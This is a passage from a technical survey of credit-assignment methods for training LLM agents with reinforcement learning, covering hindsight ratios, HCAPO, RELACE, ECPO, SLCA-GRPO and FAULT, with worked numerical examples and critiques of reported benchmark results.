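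Tang and colleagues found the opposite in search, but the two results are compatible. A searching agent needs only one path that works, whereas an agent in training continues from each state with its current policy, so the average reflects its usual mistakes.

The discount matters for a similar reason. Suppose one route takes five steps and always succeeds, while another takes two steps and succeeds half the time. With a discount of 0.95, the reliable route scores 0.77 and the short one 0.45. With a discount of 0.55, the short route scores higher, at 0.15 against 0.05. In ALFWorld, lowering the discount from 0.95 to 0.55 reduced success from 95.7% to 90.7%.

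As with GiGPO and GraphGPO, the agent also benefited from whole-run credit. Its success rate was 92.5% with step credit alone and 71.1% with whole-run credit alone.

### When results are random or different histories look alike

If an action can have several results, V(s′) / V(s) is the hindsight ratio for the action together with the result that followed, not for the action alone. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish the two ratios explicitly. Their own score, which they calculate after the result arrives, also applies to the action and its result together.

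In the archive example, call B gets a ratio of 0.90 / 0.35 = 2.57 when the archive returns the document and 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43 when it returns an error. The agent made the same good call each time, but a method that used these ratios would reward it in the first case and penalize it in the second. Over many runs the ratios average to the correct 2.14, since 0.8 × 2.57 + 0.2 × 0.43 = 2.14.

Their logarithms, which GraphHCA uses, do not. After call B, the average of log V(s′) is

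0.8 × log 0.90 + 0.2 × log 0.15 = −0.46

which is the logarithm of 0.63. GraphHCA's step credit would therefore treat B like a call that always leaves the agent with a 63% chance of success. A call that always left it with a 65% chance would get more credit on average than B, although B succeeds 75% of the time. Averaging the scores of all the results of a call before taking the logarithm would avoid this, if the agent made the call often enough from the same state.

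Zhu and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about this problem, because actions in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban normally have predictable effects. Tools that sometimes fail or websites that change between visits would be a harder test.

Merging states can also hide the effect of a good action. Suppose an agent can read a key document and then go to a search page, or go straight to the search page. It takes each route equally often, and succeeds 90% of the time if it has read the document and 10% if it hasn't. If the graph merges the two visits to the search page, that page gets a score of about 0.50, leaving aside any later discount. The document page, one step earlier, gets 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The step credit is then slightly higher for skipping the document, and only the credit for whole runs is still higher for reading it.

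Delayed Effect has the same structure because the states after the first choice look alike. A graph that merged them would give both choices the same step credit, even though this is the problem where the original state-based method did best.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores combine visits with different histories and numbers of steps remaining. In ALFWorld, where a run can last 50 steps, an agent in the same room is much more likely to succeed at step 5 than at step 48. Including the full history in each state would separate these visits, but few states would then recur. Without recurring states, GraphHCA, like GiGPO, gives the same credit as GRPO.

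## Using the language model to judge its past actions

Instead of estimating hindsight probabilities, GraphHCA counts how often runs succeed from each state, which works only if states recur. A language model with the outcome in its prompt can assign a hindsight probability to any action the agent took, even in a situation that arose only once. Two training methods from 2026, HCAPO and RELACE, are based on this idea.

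### How HCAPO scores an action

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* introduced HCAPO in March 2026. The agent attempts each task eight times, as in GRPO. HCAPO then adds each run's final state to the prompt for every earlier step and has the model compute how probable the action it took is under the new prompt. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of the original action, without writing a new one.

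Actions differ in length, so HCAPO averages the log-probabilities of an action's tokens. It divides the average by 5 and converts it back:

score(aₜ) = exp( average log-probability of the tokens of aₜ given the outcome / 5 )

It divides each score by the average score of all actions in the same run and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This is its estimate of the hindsight ratio, ρₜ. It then multiplies the ratio by the discounted return:

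Qᴴₜ = ρₜ · γ^(T−t) · R

R is the terminal reward, T − t is the number of actions that remained, and γ is 0.95. For a successful run of three actions, with a reward of 1, the calculation might look like this:

| Action | Typical token probability given the outcome | Score | Ratio after limiting | Discounted return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
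| Second | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The limits keep the largest ratio within 1.5 times the smallest, and the discount can outweigh that difference. An action with the highest possible ratio gets a slightly smaller weighted return than an action eight steps later with the lowest (1.2 × 0.95⁸ = 0.796, against 0.8). In long ALFWorld runs, timing can therefore affect the weighted return more than the model's judgment does.

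Finally, HCAPO standardizes the weighted returns across the eight runs and adds the result to GRPO's credit for the whole run. Unlike GiGPO, it compares actions taken in different situations. The paper argues that this comparison still singles out decisive actions. If the chance of success is low before a breakthrough and high after it, the average lies in between, so the breakthrough scores above average. But by the same argument, routine actions after the breakthrough also score above average.

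### What HCAPO gained

These are the success rates in the HCAPO paper, with the spread across three repetitions:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6% | 77.6 ± 5.2% | 56.8 ± 3.8% | 66.1 ± 3.7% |
| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7% | 90.8 ± 1.3% | 65.0 ± 3.2% | 72.8 ± 3.2% |
| HCAPO | 87.0 ± 4.1% | 91.4 ± 2.3% | 68.5 ± 1.0% | 73.8 ± 2.8% |

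HCAPO beat GRPO by 8 to 14 points. It led GiGPO by at most 3.5 points, and in three of the four columns by no more than 1 point, which is well within the spread.

Even HCAPO's lead over GRPO is uncertain on WebShop. The HCAPO team took its GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers instead of running those methods itself. Cheng and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO and got 71.4% and 75.0% on WebShop, higher than HCAPO's 68.5% and 73.8%. On ALFWorld, HCAPO still beats their GRPO results by about 8 to 9 points.

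The paper also reports results for agents trained to answer questions with a search engine. It gives HCAPO's average score over seven test sets as 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.3% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 42.1% and 47.2% for GiGPO. But the seven HCAPO scores listed for each model average 43.5% and 47.3%, so the two methods were practically tied with the larger model.

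HCAPO's agents finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO's. The paper attributes this to the hindsight score exposing redundant actions. HCAPO's discount is another possible cause, because it gives shorter runs higher returns and GRPO has none. The paper also shows that redundant actions became rarer during training, but it defines them as actions with a low hindsight score. Training favors actions with high scores, so low-scoring actions would be expected to become rarer even if the score were bad at identifying redundancy.

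In ALFWorld, the smaller model's success rate rose from 72.8% with no step credit to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% as the credit's weight rose to 0.2, 0.5 and 1. This test also can't separate the effect of the model's judgment from that of the discounted return, because the step credit contains both the return and the hindsight ratio. A version with every ratio fixed at 1 would show how much the model's judgment contributes, but the paper doesn't report one.

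In HCAPO, the model gave high scores to actions such as cleaning an object, but sometimes gave low scores to the steps that made them possible, such as walking to the right place or opening a cabinet. One addition to HCAPO therefore averages each action's weighted return with that of the next action. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%, but the smaller model gained only 0.2 points.

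Scoring an existing action is fast because the model can process all its tokens at once, whereas it has to write a new action one token at a time. Scoring took about 8.3% of HCAPO's training time.

### The missing denominator

In theory, HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by its original probability, but it never computes the original probability. It substitutes the average hindsight probability of the different actions in one run. The paper justifies this by noting that an action's original probability equals its hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. For call A in the earlier example, that average is 0.35 × 0.571 + 0.65 × 0.923 = 0.80, which matches its original probability. But HCAPO averages over different actions in a run that had only one outcome, so its average shows how predictable the run's actions were in general, not how likely this particular action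 was beforehand.

*RELACE*, published in October 2026, objects that an action may score highly in hindsight because it was likely to begin with. In the A/B example, call A is more probable than call B even given success (0.571 against 0.429), so a score without the denominator would favor the worse call.

RELACE has the model score each action under two prompts, the original and one that contains the final observation. It divides the second score by the first. It then divides this ratio by its average over the run and limits the resulting weight to between 0.8 and 1.2. Like HCAPO, RELACE multiplies the discounted return by this weight. It then averages each weighted return with the next one. Next, it compares actions taken from matching states, as GiGPO does, and adds GRPO's credit for the whole run. States match if their text is at least 95% similar. In a timing run on WebShop, the extra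 scoring took 6.9 of the 86 seconds in each training round.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the resulting agents succeeded in 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4% of WebShop tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they succeeded in 97.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.3% of WebShop tasks. These rates are higher than those of all the trained baselines in the paper, but the baseline results again come from other papers. The lead over GraphGPO on WebShop was 0.8 points for the smaller model, where the two methods had spreads of 2.7 and 3.9 points. GraphHCA, which needs no extra scoring by the model, has almost the same reported success rates as RELACE.

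To test the denominator, RELACE's authors compared four variants on WebShop with the smaller model:

| Variant | Return of the action | Returns it is compared with | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Unweighted | Unweighted | 73.83% |
| Hindsight score only | Multiplied by the score given the outcome | Weighted the same way | 75.78% |
| Ratio on one side | Multiplied by RELACE's ratio | Unweighted | 60.94% |
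| Full RELACE | Multiplied by RELACE's ratio | Weighted the same way | 79.43% |

Adding the denominator, the difference between the second and fourth variants, raised success by 3.65 points. This is the most direct evidence for RELACE's objection, but it is weak. The paper reports no spread for the second and third variants. Their success rates match 97 and 78 successes out of 128, the size of a validation batch, so each may come from a single run, in which case the gain would be about five tasks.

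The third variant did worst, even at its peak of 60.94%. It subtracts an average of unweighted returns from a weighted one, so an action can get credit or blame merely because its weight differs from 1. If the unweighted returns are nearly equal, dividing by their small standard deviation makes this error much larger.

RELACE differs from the GiGPO baseline in several ways, including its discount of 0.6 rather than 0.95. The ratio can range only from 0.8 to 1.2, which is too narrow to offset one extra step at a discount of 0.6, since 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 is less than 0.8. Before smoothing, a successful action with fewer steps left therefore always gets the higher weighted return, and the ratio only ranks successful actions with the same number of steps left. Running GiGPO with the same discount and smoothing would show how much the ratio adds.

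### When two prompts give a true hindsight ratio

Dividing one score by another gives a hindsight ratio only if both scores come from a single consistent distribution of actions and outcomes. Training a language model doesn't guarantee this, as Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*.

RELACE's second prompt makes a mismatch likely. In the published templates, it replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the exact page or observation on which the run ended. In one of the paper's examples, the agent begins by searching for a shirt with the fabric, color, size and price limit that the customer asked for. The final page shows the chosen color, size and price, but not the customer's price limit. Parts of the query would be hard to predict from the final page alone, however useful the query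 was.

The paper's measurements suggest that changing the prompt has a large effect. Over the first 50 rounds of training on WebShop, the actions averaged a score of 0.92 under the original prompt and 0.28 under the second. If the two prompts were consistent, learning the outcome would on average make the agent's actual actions more probable or leave them unchanged, because the average of log(h/π) over many runs is the mutual information between action and outcome, which can't be negative. A drop this large must therefore come mostly from something other than the outcome. Dividing by the run's average removes any drop that all the actions share, but not a drop that is larger for search queries than for clicks.

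Related methods for training models to reason also score each token by comparing its probability under two prompts. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores are higher for correct solutions. For each solution to a competition math problem, a separate model wrote one helpful explanation and one plausible but wrong one. Each token's score compared its probability given the first with its probability given the second. Averaged over a solution, the scores separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.505, no better than guessing. Models trained with these scores in five different ways solved 24% to 34% of the problems, while a model trained with GRPO alone solved 64%.

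The same kind of score worked well on a set of biology questions, with another model and the correct answer in the prompt. AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92, and training improved results by 27% to 28%. Because the model, the subject and the added information all differed, we can't tell which of them mattered. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking whether the scores separate successes from failures before training on them. Neither the HCAPO paper nor *RELACE* reports such a check, and *RELACE* leaves the relation between its scores and the usefulness of actions to future work.

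Including the denominator doesn't remove credit for empty phrases either. Shen and colleagues found that on a programming problem, a stock opening sentence and routine import statements earned about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Such text can become more probable when the model is given the feedback, whatever the problem. To correct for this, they score the same response with a different problem in the prompt and subtract part of that score, so more of the remaining credit goes to text that depends on the problem.

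### A bias that remains with exact ratios

Even if a method computed every hindsight ratio exactly, multiplying the ratio by the return of the action's own run would not give the action value on average. *RELACE* notes that the hindsight identity averages over all runs from a state, whichever action began them, and that the identity doesn't make *RELACE*'s estimates unbiased. For rewards of 1 and 0 and no discount, the size of the bias follows from the identity.

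The exact ratio for success is Q/V. Over all runs from the state, a fraction V succeed, so the average weighted return is

V × Q/V = Q

HCAPO and RELACE apply an action's ratio only to runs in which the agent took that action. A fraction Q of those runs succeed, so the average becomes

Q × Q/V = Q²/V

For calls A and B, with V = 0.35, this gives 0.18 and 1.61 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. The second figure is impossible, since a success rate can't exceed 1. B appears nine times as good as A, when it is three times as good.

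Within one state, V is the same for every action, so the order stays correct, but actions from different states may be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose one action succeeds 70% of the time in a state where the agent usually succeeds 50% of the time, and another succeeds 80% of the time in a state where 80% is usual. Their weighted returns are 0.98 and 0.80, so the action with the lower Q ranks higher.

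Q²/V doesn't measure improvement over the agent's usual behavior either, so the first action's larger improvement doesn't justify that reversal. An action that succeeds 20% of the time where the usual rate is 10% gets 0.40, half as much as the action that succeeds 80% of the time where the usual rate is also 80%.

RELACE mostly avoids these reversals by comparing actions from matching states, while HCAPO is vulnerable to them. Limiting the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 reduces the distortion in both methods. Calls A and B would then average 0.20 and 0.90, but the first two actions in the comparison across states would average 0.84 and 0.80, which is still the wrong order. These figures assume exact ratios, so they don't include the language model's own errors.

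### Failed runs and protected successes

HCAPO and RELACE both multiply the hindsight ratio by the return, which is 0 when a run fails, so the ratio then has no effect. (Both papers use at most small penalties for invalid actions along the way.) RELACE still scores every action of a failed run under both prompts, although the results are then multiplied by zero. In HCAPO, the mistake that caused the failure therefore gets the same weighted return as the good actions before it. RELACE can distinguish them only by using other runs. An action in a failed run gets negative step credit if another run succeeded from the same state, and no step credit if every run from that state failed.

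This discards useful information, especially early in training, when most runs fail and some of their actions still make progress. Failure can reveal as much about an action as success does. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that uses both outcomes:

log( P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ) = logit Q(s, a) − logit V(s)

Here logit p means log(p / (1 − p)). Call A gets −0.48 and call B gets +1.72, which ranks them in the same order as their action values. Like the single ratio, the formula requires consistent probabilities, and prompts that only describe a good and a bad solution may not produce them.

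Other training methods can still distinguish between actions in a failed run because they don't multiply the credit by the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model rereads its attempt after receiving feedback, such as an error message. Tokens that are less probable given the feedback get negative scores, so the model can learn which part of a failed attempt to avoid. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a separate value estimator and credits each action with the change in the predicted chance of success. If the predictions in a failed run are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and finally 0, the three actions get +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, so the first gets positive credit even though the run failed. The full method also adds a share of later changes to each action's credit. With a share of 100%, the credit equals the outcome minus the prediction before the action, and every action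 in a failed run is again penalized.

HCAPO and RELACE both set an action's step credit to zero if it is negative, but only in successful runs. Both papers call this a "do-no-harm" mask. *RELACE* explains that a comparison based on a few runs can be negative by chance. There may be another reason for the mask. HCAPO's model gave low scores to opening cabinets, and penalizing such steps could damage a strategy that works.

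The mask removes deserved penalties along with mistaken ones, so the many actions that Cheng and colleagues found to make no progress in successful runs keep the full positive credit from GRPO. The HCAPO paper describes its method as penalizing redundant actions in successful runs, but with the mask, such an action gets a smaller bonus than a useful one and never less credit than GRPO alone would give it.

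The original theory treats these cases in the opposite way. Harutyunyan and colleagues derived a correct weight for an action's own runs, which multiplies the return by 1 − π/h instead of h/π. This weight equals 1 − V/Q for a successful run, and a failed run again gets no credit because its return is zero. Call A gets −0.40 each time it succeeds and call B gets +0.53. Averaged over all their runs, including failures, these come to −0.10 and +0.40, exactly their advantages. With rewards of 1 and 0, this formula gives negative credit only in successful runs, so the mask would delete it and call A would get zero. HCAPO and RELACE can still penalize call A, because they subtract an average and call A's frequent failures fall below it. Every penalty in their step credit therefore depends on failed runs, although the model's judgment has no effect on the returns of those runs.

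### No test during search

None of the papers on HCAPO, RELACE or the related methods above tests whether hindsight scores would help an agent choose its next action in a search. The closest case is in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from its own rereading. It notes that the method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* can work on a single hard question after training has ended. The model tries the question, receives feedback, updates its parameters and tries again. This is still training, not tree search, because the policy changes between attempts.

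The scores, in their present form, wouldn't suit a search well. An agent choosing an action doesn't know how the run will end, so it would have to use the outcome of a branch it has already finished. If every finished branch has failed, every weighted return is zero and the scores can't guide the next attempt. Once a branch has succeeded and the environment has confirmed it, the agent can usually submit that answer and stop. The scores might help if the branch succeeded in a simulator and the agent still had to act in the real environment, or if the agent faced a similar task next.

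## How credit goes to the wrong action

Training can credit the wrong action even when it scores every run correctly. A hindsight score that isn't divided by the action's original probability favors actions that were likely anyway, and mean backup lowers the value of a good first action because of later mistakes. Credit can also go wrong when the agent has tried an action too few times, when a method compares unlike situations, or when a score for one part of a run affects the credit for another. An extra reward may favor something other than success, and a penalty may fall on a harmless step. All the experiments on these errors studied training, not search.

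### Rare actions that happen to succeed

GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, may have only one try of an action to go on. Suppose eight runs of a household task reach the same point in a kitchen, where the agent has to find a mug. In seven runs it opens the cabinet, and four of them succeed. In the eighth it opens the microwave and succeeds. Ignoring the discount, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so opening the microwave gets a credit of

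(1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77

Opening the cabinet gets an average credit of −0.11. But if the microwave were no better than the cabinet, a single try would still succeed 57% of the time. It takes nearly 400 tries of each action to reliably tell one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50%.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of lopsided evidence becomes more common as an agent improves, because the agent mostly repeats the same actions and only occasionally tries others. In ALFWorld, the share of compared states with such evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training.

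They call the problem a bias, but their proof covers only the cases in which the rare action succeeds. The error may be larger when the rare action fails by bad luck. If the common action succeeds in six of seven runs, a single run of the rare action gets +0.38 if it succeeds and −1.73 if it fails. *AdaStep* (2026) shows that before the division by the standard deviation, these errors average out, except that all differences are slightly understated. The problem is mainly noise, because GiGPO estimates an action's value from a single run and the state's value from only a few. *AdaStep* therefore recommends giving noisy comparisons less weight instead of discarding them.

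Li and colleagues' method, ECPO, also does this. It first averages the returns of each action and moves that average toward the average for the state:

adjusted value = (n · action's average + 2 · state's average) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of times the agent took the action. The microwave's value falls from 1 to 0.75, while the cabinet's barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.58. ECPO standardizes the adjusted values and multiplies the result by a weight:

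weight = tanh(N / 2) · B / (B + W)

N is the number of visits to the state, and the tanh term is close to 1 unless N is very small. B is the variance in returns between actions, and W is the variance among runs that took the same action. In the example, B is 0.020 and W is 0.214, so the weight is 0.09.

| Calculation | Credit for the microwave |
|---|---|
| GiGPO | +0.77 |
| ECPO, adjusted values only | +1.34 |
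| ECPO, with the weight | +0.11 |
| ECPO, with the minimum weight of 0.5 used in the experiments | +0.67 |

Adjusting the values raises the credit here because ECPO then divides by the standard deviation of the two adjusted values (0.09) instead of that of the eight returns (0.48). The weight would correct this, but the minimum weight used in the experiments removes most of the correction. Li and colleagues prove that adjustment alone cuts a lucky action's credit by at least two-thirds only when the divisor stays the same.

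These are the success rates they report, with the spread over three repetitions where it is legible:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 87.5 ± 0.6% | 90.8 ± 1.3% | 64.6 ± 3.1% | 72.4 ± 2.6% |
| ECPO | 92.7 ± 0.7% | 91.9% | 71.9 ± 1.7% | 74.7 ± 3.0% |

The gains are clear for the smaller model but within the noise for the larger one. Other teams have reported between 86.7% and 90.9% for GiGPO with the smaller model in ALFWorld, so even the 5.2-point gain is only slightly larger than the spread between teams' results.

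On ALFWorld, the adjusted values alone raised the smaller model's success rate to 89.8%, and the weight alone raised it to 89.6%. Some of the gain from the adjusted values may come from averaging, which gives an action the same credit each time the agent takes it in a given state, whatever happened later in the run. ECPO also gives no step credit in roughly the first seven steps of a run. This rule would exclude most states in WebShop, where agents trained with GRPO or HCAPO finish in about six to eight steps. Li and colleagues didn't test GiGPO with this rule alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better estimates.

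Collecting more runs also reduces the noise. GiGPO's success rate rose from 71.9% with four runs per task to 87.5% with eight and 90.6% with ten. ECPO did better with eight runs than GiGPO with ten, and its extra calculations took only 0.3 seconds per training round.

### Identical screens with different histories

More runs don't help if the comparison is between actions taken in different situations. GiGPO and ECPO normally treat two visits as the same state when the agent sees the same text. Suppose the task is to put a washed plate on a table, and eight runs reach a counter with only a knife on it. In four runs, the agent is already carrying the washed plate, so it goes to the table and succeeds every time. In the other four, it hasn't found a plate yet, so it opens a drawer to look for one, and one run succeeds.

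The agent chose sensibly in every run, but GiGPO assigns a credit of +0.77 to going to the table and an average of −0.77 to opening the drawer. Training on this credit would make the agent less likely to open the drawer when it has no plate, even though it should keep looking then.

ECPO's weight makes this harder to notice. It is 0.60 here, compared with 0.09 for the lucky microwave, because outcomes differ strongly between the two actions, but the weight doesn't establish that the plate caused the difference.

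*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that a model's prompt includes its recent history, so two visits to the same screen can involve different prompts. Its method, HGPO, places each action in several nested groups. Actions in the widest group share only the current state, and those in narrower groups also share more of the history. HGPO takes a weighted average of the credits from these groups. If the history shows who has the plate, the narrower groups separate the two kinds of visit.

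Narrower groups contain fewer runs, and a group in which every run has the same return provides no step credit, as *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In the plate example, the four runs with the plate would get no step credit once separated, assuming they took equally long to finish. That is the right result, since the agent took the same action in all four and there is no other action to compare it with.

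Matching exact text can also separate situations that differ only in wording. *BiPACE* (2026) therefore groups states by the model's internal activations and averages the returns of the same action within each group. A group could still combine the two kinds of visit if the model represents them similarly.

### When the final answer changes the credit for a tool call

In a run, an agent often calls tools and then writes an answer for the user. GRPO gives both parts the same credit. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks whether a refund can go back to the original payment method. The agent correctly looks up the order and the refund policy, which allows only store credit for opened items. It then answers "Yes", although the item has been opened. If GRPO penalizes this run, it also penalizes the two correct lookups.

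GRPO can also reward an unnecessary action when the run's answer is good. In another case, a user asks for the current stock prices of Apple and Microsoft. The agent makes an unnecessary company search and requests the two prices separately instead of together, but its answer is correct. The tool calls score 0.65 and the answer scores 1.00. If other runs of the task average 0.80 for tool calls and 0.60 for the answer, this run's total of 1.65 is above the average of 1.40, so GRPO rewards the unnecessary search along with the good answer.

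SLCA-GRPO standardizes the tool-call score and the answer score separately. The last continuous stretch of text that the model writes gets credit only for the quality of the answer, and everything before it gets credit only for the tool calls. In the stock example, the calls score 0.15 below average and lose credit, while the answer scores 0.40 above average and gains credit. A program scores the calls mainly by comparing them with a reference list, and a language model rates the answer. During training, another language model simulates the tools' responses.

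Zhan and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, using the same data and reward scores. They tested both on held-out tasks from the training source (Toucan), single function calls (BFCL) and the customer-service tasks of Tau2-Bench. The figures are averages over three repetitions:

| Agent's model | Toucan, GRPO | Toucan, SLCA-GRPO | BFCL, GRPO | BFCL, SLCA-GRPO | Tau2-Bench, GRPO | Tau2-Bench, SLCA-GRPO |
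|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.1% | 76.5% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 79.1% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 79.0% | 67.0% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 44.7% |

The Toucan results are the weakest evidence because success there means scoring at least 0.9 on the same comparison with reference calls that SLCA-GRPO uses to train the calls. Tau2-Bench instead checks whether the agent completes the task, and the two larger models gained 9 and 10 points on it.

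In a further test with the 7-billion-parameter model, success on Tau2-Bench fell from 41.0% with separate scores to 34.0% when the answer's score also affected the tool calls, but it was 41.4% when the tool score also affected the answer. Adding the answer's score also changed the size of the updates to tool calls, which may explain part of the drop. Giving the tool score more weight in ordinary GRPO helped less than separating the scores, reaching 35.2% at best.

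Separating the scores has a drawback, because the quality of an answer contains some information about the calls. An agent can't answer well without the right data. In another of Zhan and colleagues' cases, a user asks where an order is, and the agent requests the order's history instead of its status. The history shows that the order is out for delivery, and the agent answers correctly. The call was good by the definition of action value, but SLCA-GRPO penalizes it because it isn't on the reference list.

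Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tool score can undervalue valid alternatives. They also tried a score from a judge that decided only whether the agent had solved the task. SLCA-GRPO still did better than GRPO on Tau2-Bench, scoring 30.2% against 25.5%. With either score, all the tool calls in a run receive the same credit.

### When frequent rewards make training worse

Another way to get credit for single steps is to reward the agent during the run. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a reward for predicting the next observation. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent predicts facts such as where it will be and whether it will see any objects. A program checks the prediction, and the agent receives

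reward = 0.1 · (accuracy at this step − accuracy at the previous step)

Over a whole run, the prediction rewards add up to at most 0.1, while completing the task earns 10. When every run of a task fails, though, the prediction rewards account for most of the differences in reward, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation.

If two steps earn +0.05 and −0.05, standardizing turns these into credits of +1 and −1, and the credits stay the same if the prediction reward is ten times smaller. When Wang varied the size of the reward tenfold, the largest credits in these failed groups stayed between about 7 and 9. The agent learned to make its surroundings predictable. It ended with perfect predictions but no completed tasks, and its runs used all 50 steps.

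These are the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model at the end of training:

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, but ignoring tasks where every run failed | 39.6% |
| The same, but without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

In ALFWorld and WebShop, training collapsed in all 11 runs that kept both the prediction reward and the ordinary division. Most variants had only one repetition, and all used a quarter of the usual training. That makes differences of a few points meaningless, but it can't explain a fall from about 50% to 1%. After a collapse, the agent stayed at zero in 11 further checks even with the division removed.

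The experiment shows that frequent rewards can ruin training, but not that they generally do, because the same reward was harmless without the division. Whether the agent can influence the reward also matters. Random rewards with the same variance lowered success to 23.4% but didn't make the agent fail permanently. No version of the prediction reward clearly improved on the matching method without that reward.

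Wang also trained the model to write correct descriptions of the next observation, without using them as a reward. This raised the success rate from 46.7% to 60.9%, averaged over three repetitions. But training on shuffled descriptions gave 61.8%, and training on random words gave 70.6%, so the gain didn't depend on learning what actions do.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in two text environments. Agents trained on mismatched observations made predictions 15% to 62% less accurate than those of agents trained on the right ones, yet they kept much of the improvement on their tasks. The trained agents considered more possible actions and repeated themselves less. So an agent that does better after prediction training hasn't necessarily become better at judging actions by their predicted results.

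### Penalties on the wrong step

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, also add a signal for tasks where every run fails. On ALFWorld and WebShop, their method, FAULT, subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so it avoids the amplification that Wang found. After each run, the agent rereads it with its outcome and lists its own errors, giving each a type, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects any error whose quotation doesn't appear in that step.

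FAULT then estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. It uses these estimates to set a penalty for the run, capped below the reward for success, and divides the penalty among the steps with errors. About 62% of successful runs in ALFWorld also received a penalty.

To test whether the penalties fell on the right steps, Zhu and colleagues took 300 failed ALFWorld runs from FAULT's training, 300 from GiGPO's and 48 from GRPO's. Each run had 30 steps. They used a separate language model, Qwen3.8-Max, to identify the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. Its input contained the actions and the environment's responses but not the penalties.

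They then ranked the steps of each run by penalty and found the position of the step that the judge named. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by that position. A method scores 1 on a run if the judge's step has the largest penalty and 0.5 if it has the second largest. The test allowed an error of one step in either direction.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Largest penalty within one step of the judge's choice |
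|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.266 | 9.9% |
| GiGPO | 0.303 | 11.9% |
| GRPO | 0.306 | 15.3% |
| FAULT | 0.494 | 34.1% |

FAULT agreed with the judge far more often than the other methods, but its largest penalty was still more than one step away from the judge's choice in about two-thirds of runs. GiGPO's largest penalty typically came five steps after the judge's choice. GiGPO penalizes a failed run at every state that a successful run also reached, whether or not the agent made a mistake there.

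The judge provides a useful check because it hadn't seen the methods' penalties and so couldn't favor a method based on them. Its labels show where a careful reader would place the blame, but not whether a different action at that step would have led to success. The judge also had to name one step even if several mistakes contributed. When it labeled 48 runs a second time, its choice was within one step of the first in only 75% of them. FAULT also first learned to diagnose errors by imitating another language model's diagnoses, so some of its agreement with the judge may reflect what language models tend to call an error.

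One run shows how uncertain the blame can be. The agent had to find some lettuce, clean it and put it on a side table. On its ninth step, after searching five places, it went back to the fridge it had already searched. FAULT put 82% of the penalty on that step, and the judge named the same one. But the agent had 21 steps left and wasted them searching the same places again, so skipping that visit to the fridge might have changed nothing. All eight runs of the task failed, and none shows what would have worked.

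FAULT's diagnoses are also imperfect. Before reinforcement learning began, the diagnosing model placed the main error within two steps of the reference diagnosis in 48% of test runs, below Zhu and colleagues' target of 60%. The quotation check confirms that the quoted text exists but doesn't test whether it contains a mistake.

The size of a penalty can also be wrong, because it depends on how errors correlate with failure. One common error was treating places the agent had already searched as unexplored. The first estimates linked this error with success, so its penalty was zero. After more runs, it had the strongest association with failure of any error type.

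Starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model, FAULT completed 91.0% of ALFWorld tasks and GiGPO completed 80.6%. In WebShop, FAULT made the right purchase 71.5% of the time and GiGPO 68.0%, although FAULT's training there also gave partial credit for near matches. On questions that required a search engine, FAULT scored 43.8% and GiGPO 46.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The ALFWorld gain suggests that the penalties were useful overall, but only repeating a failed attempt with a different action at the blamed step could show whether that step caused the failure.

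## Testing credit by changing one action

Counterfactual credit measures whether a different action would have changed the result. It is the outcome of a run minus the outcome the same run would have had with one action replaced:

credit = R(the run as it happened) − R(the same run with action a replaced by a′)

"The same run" means that the situation before the action and the chance events after it stay fixed. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation in three steps: infer the chance events from the observed run, replace the action, and work out the new outcome.

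### An average effect and a single run

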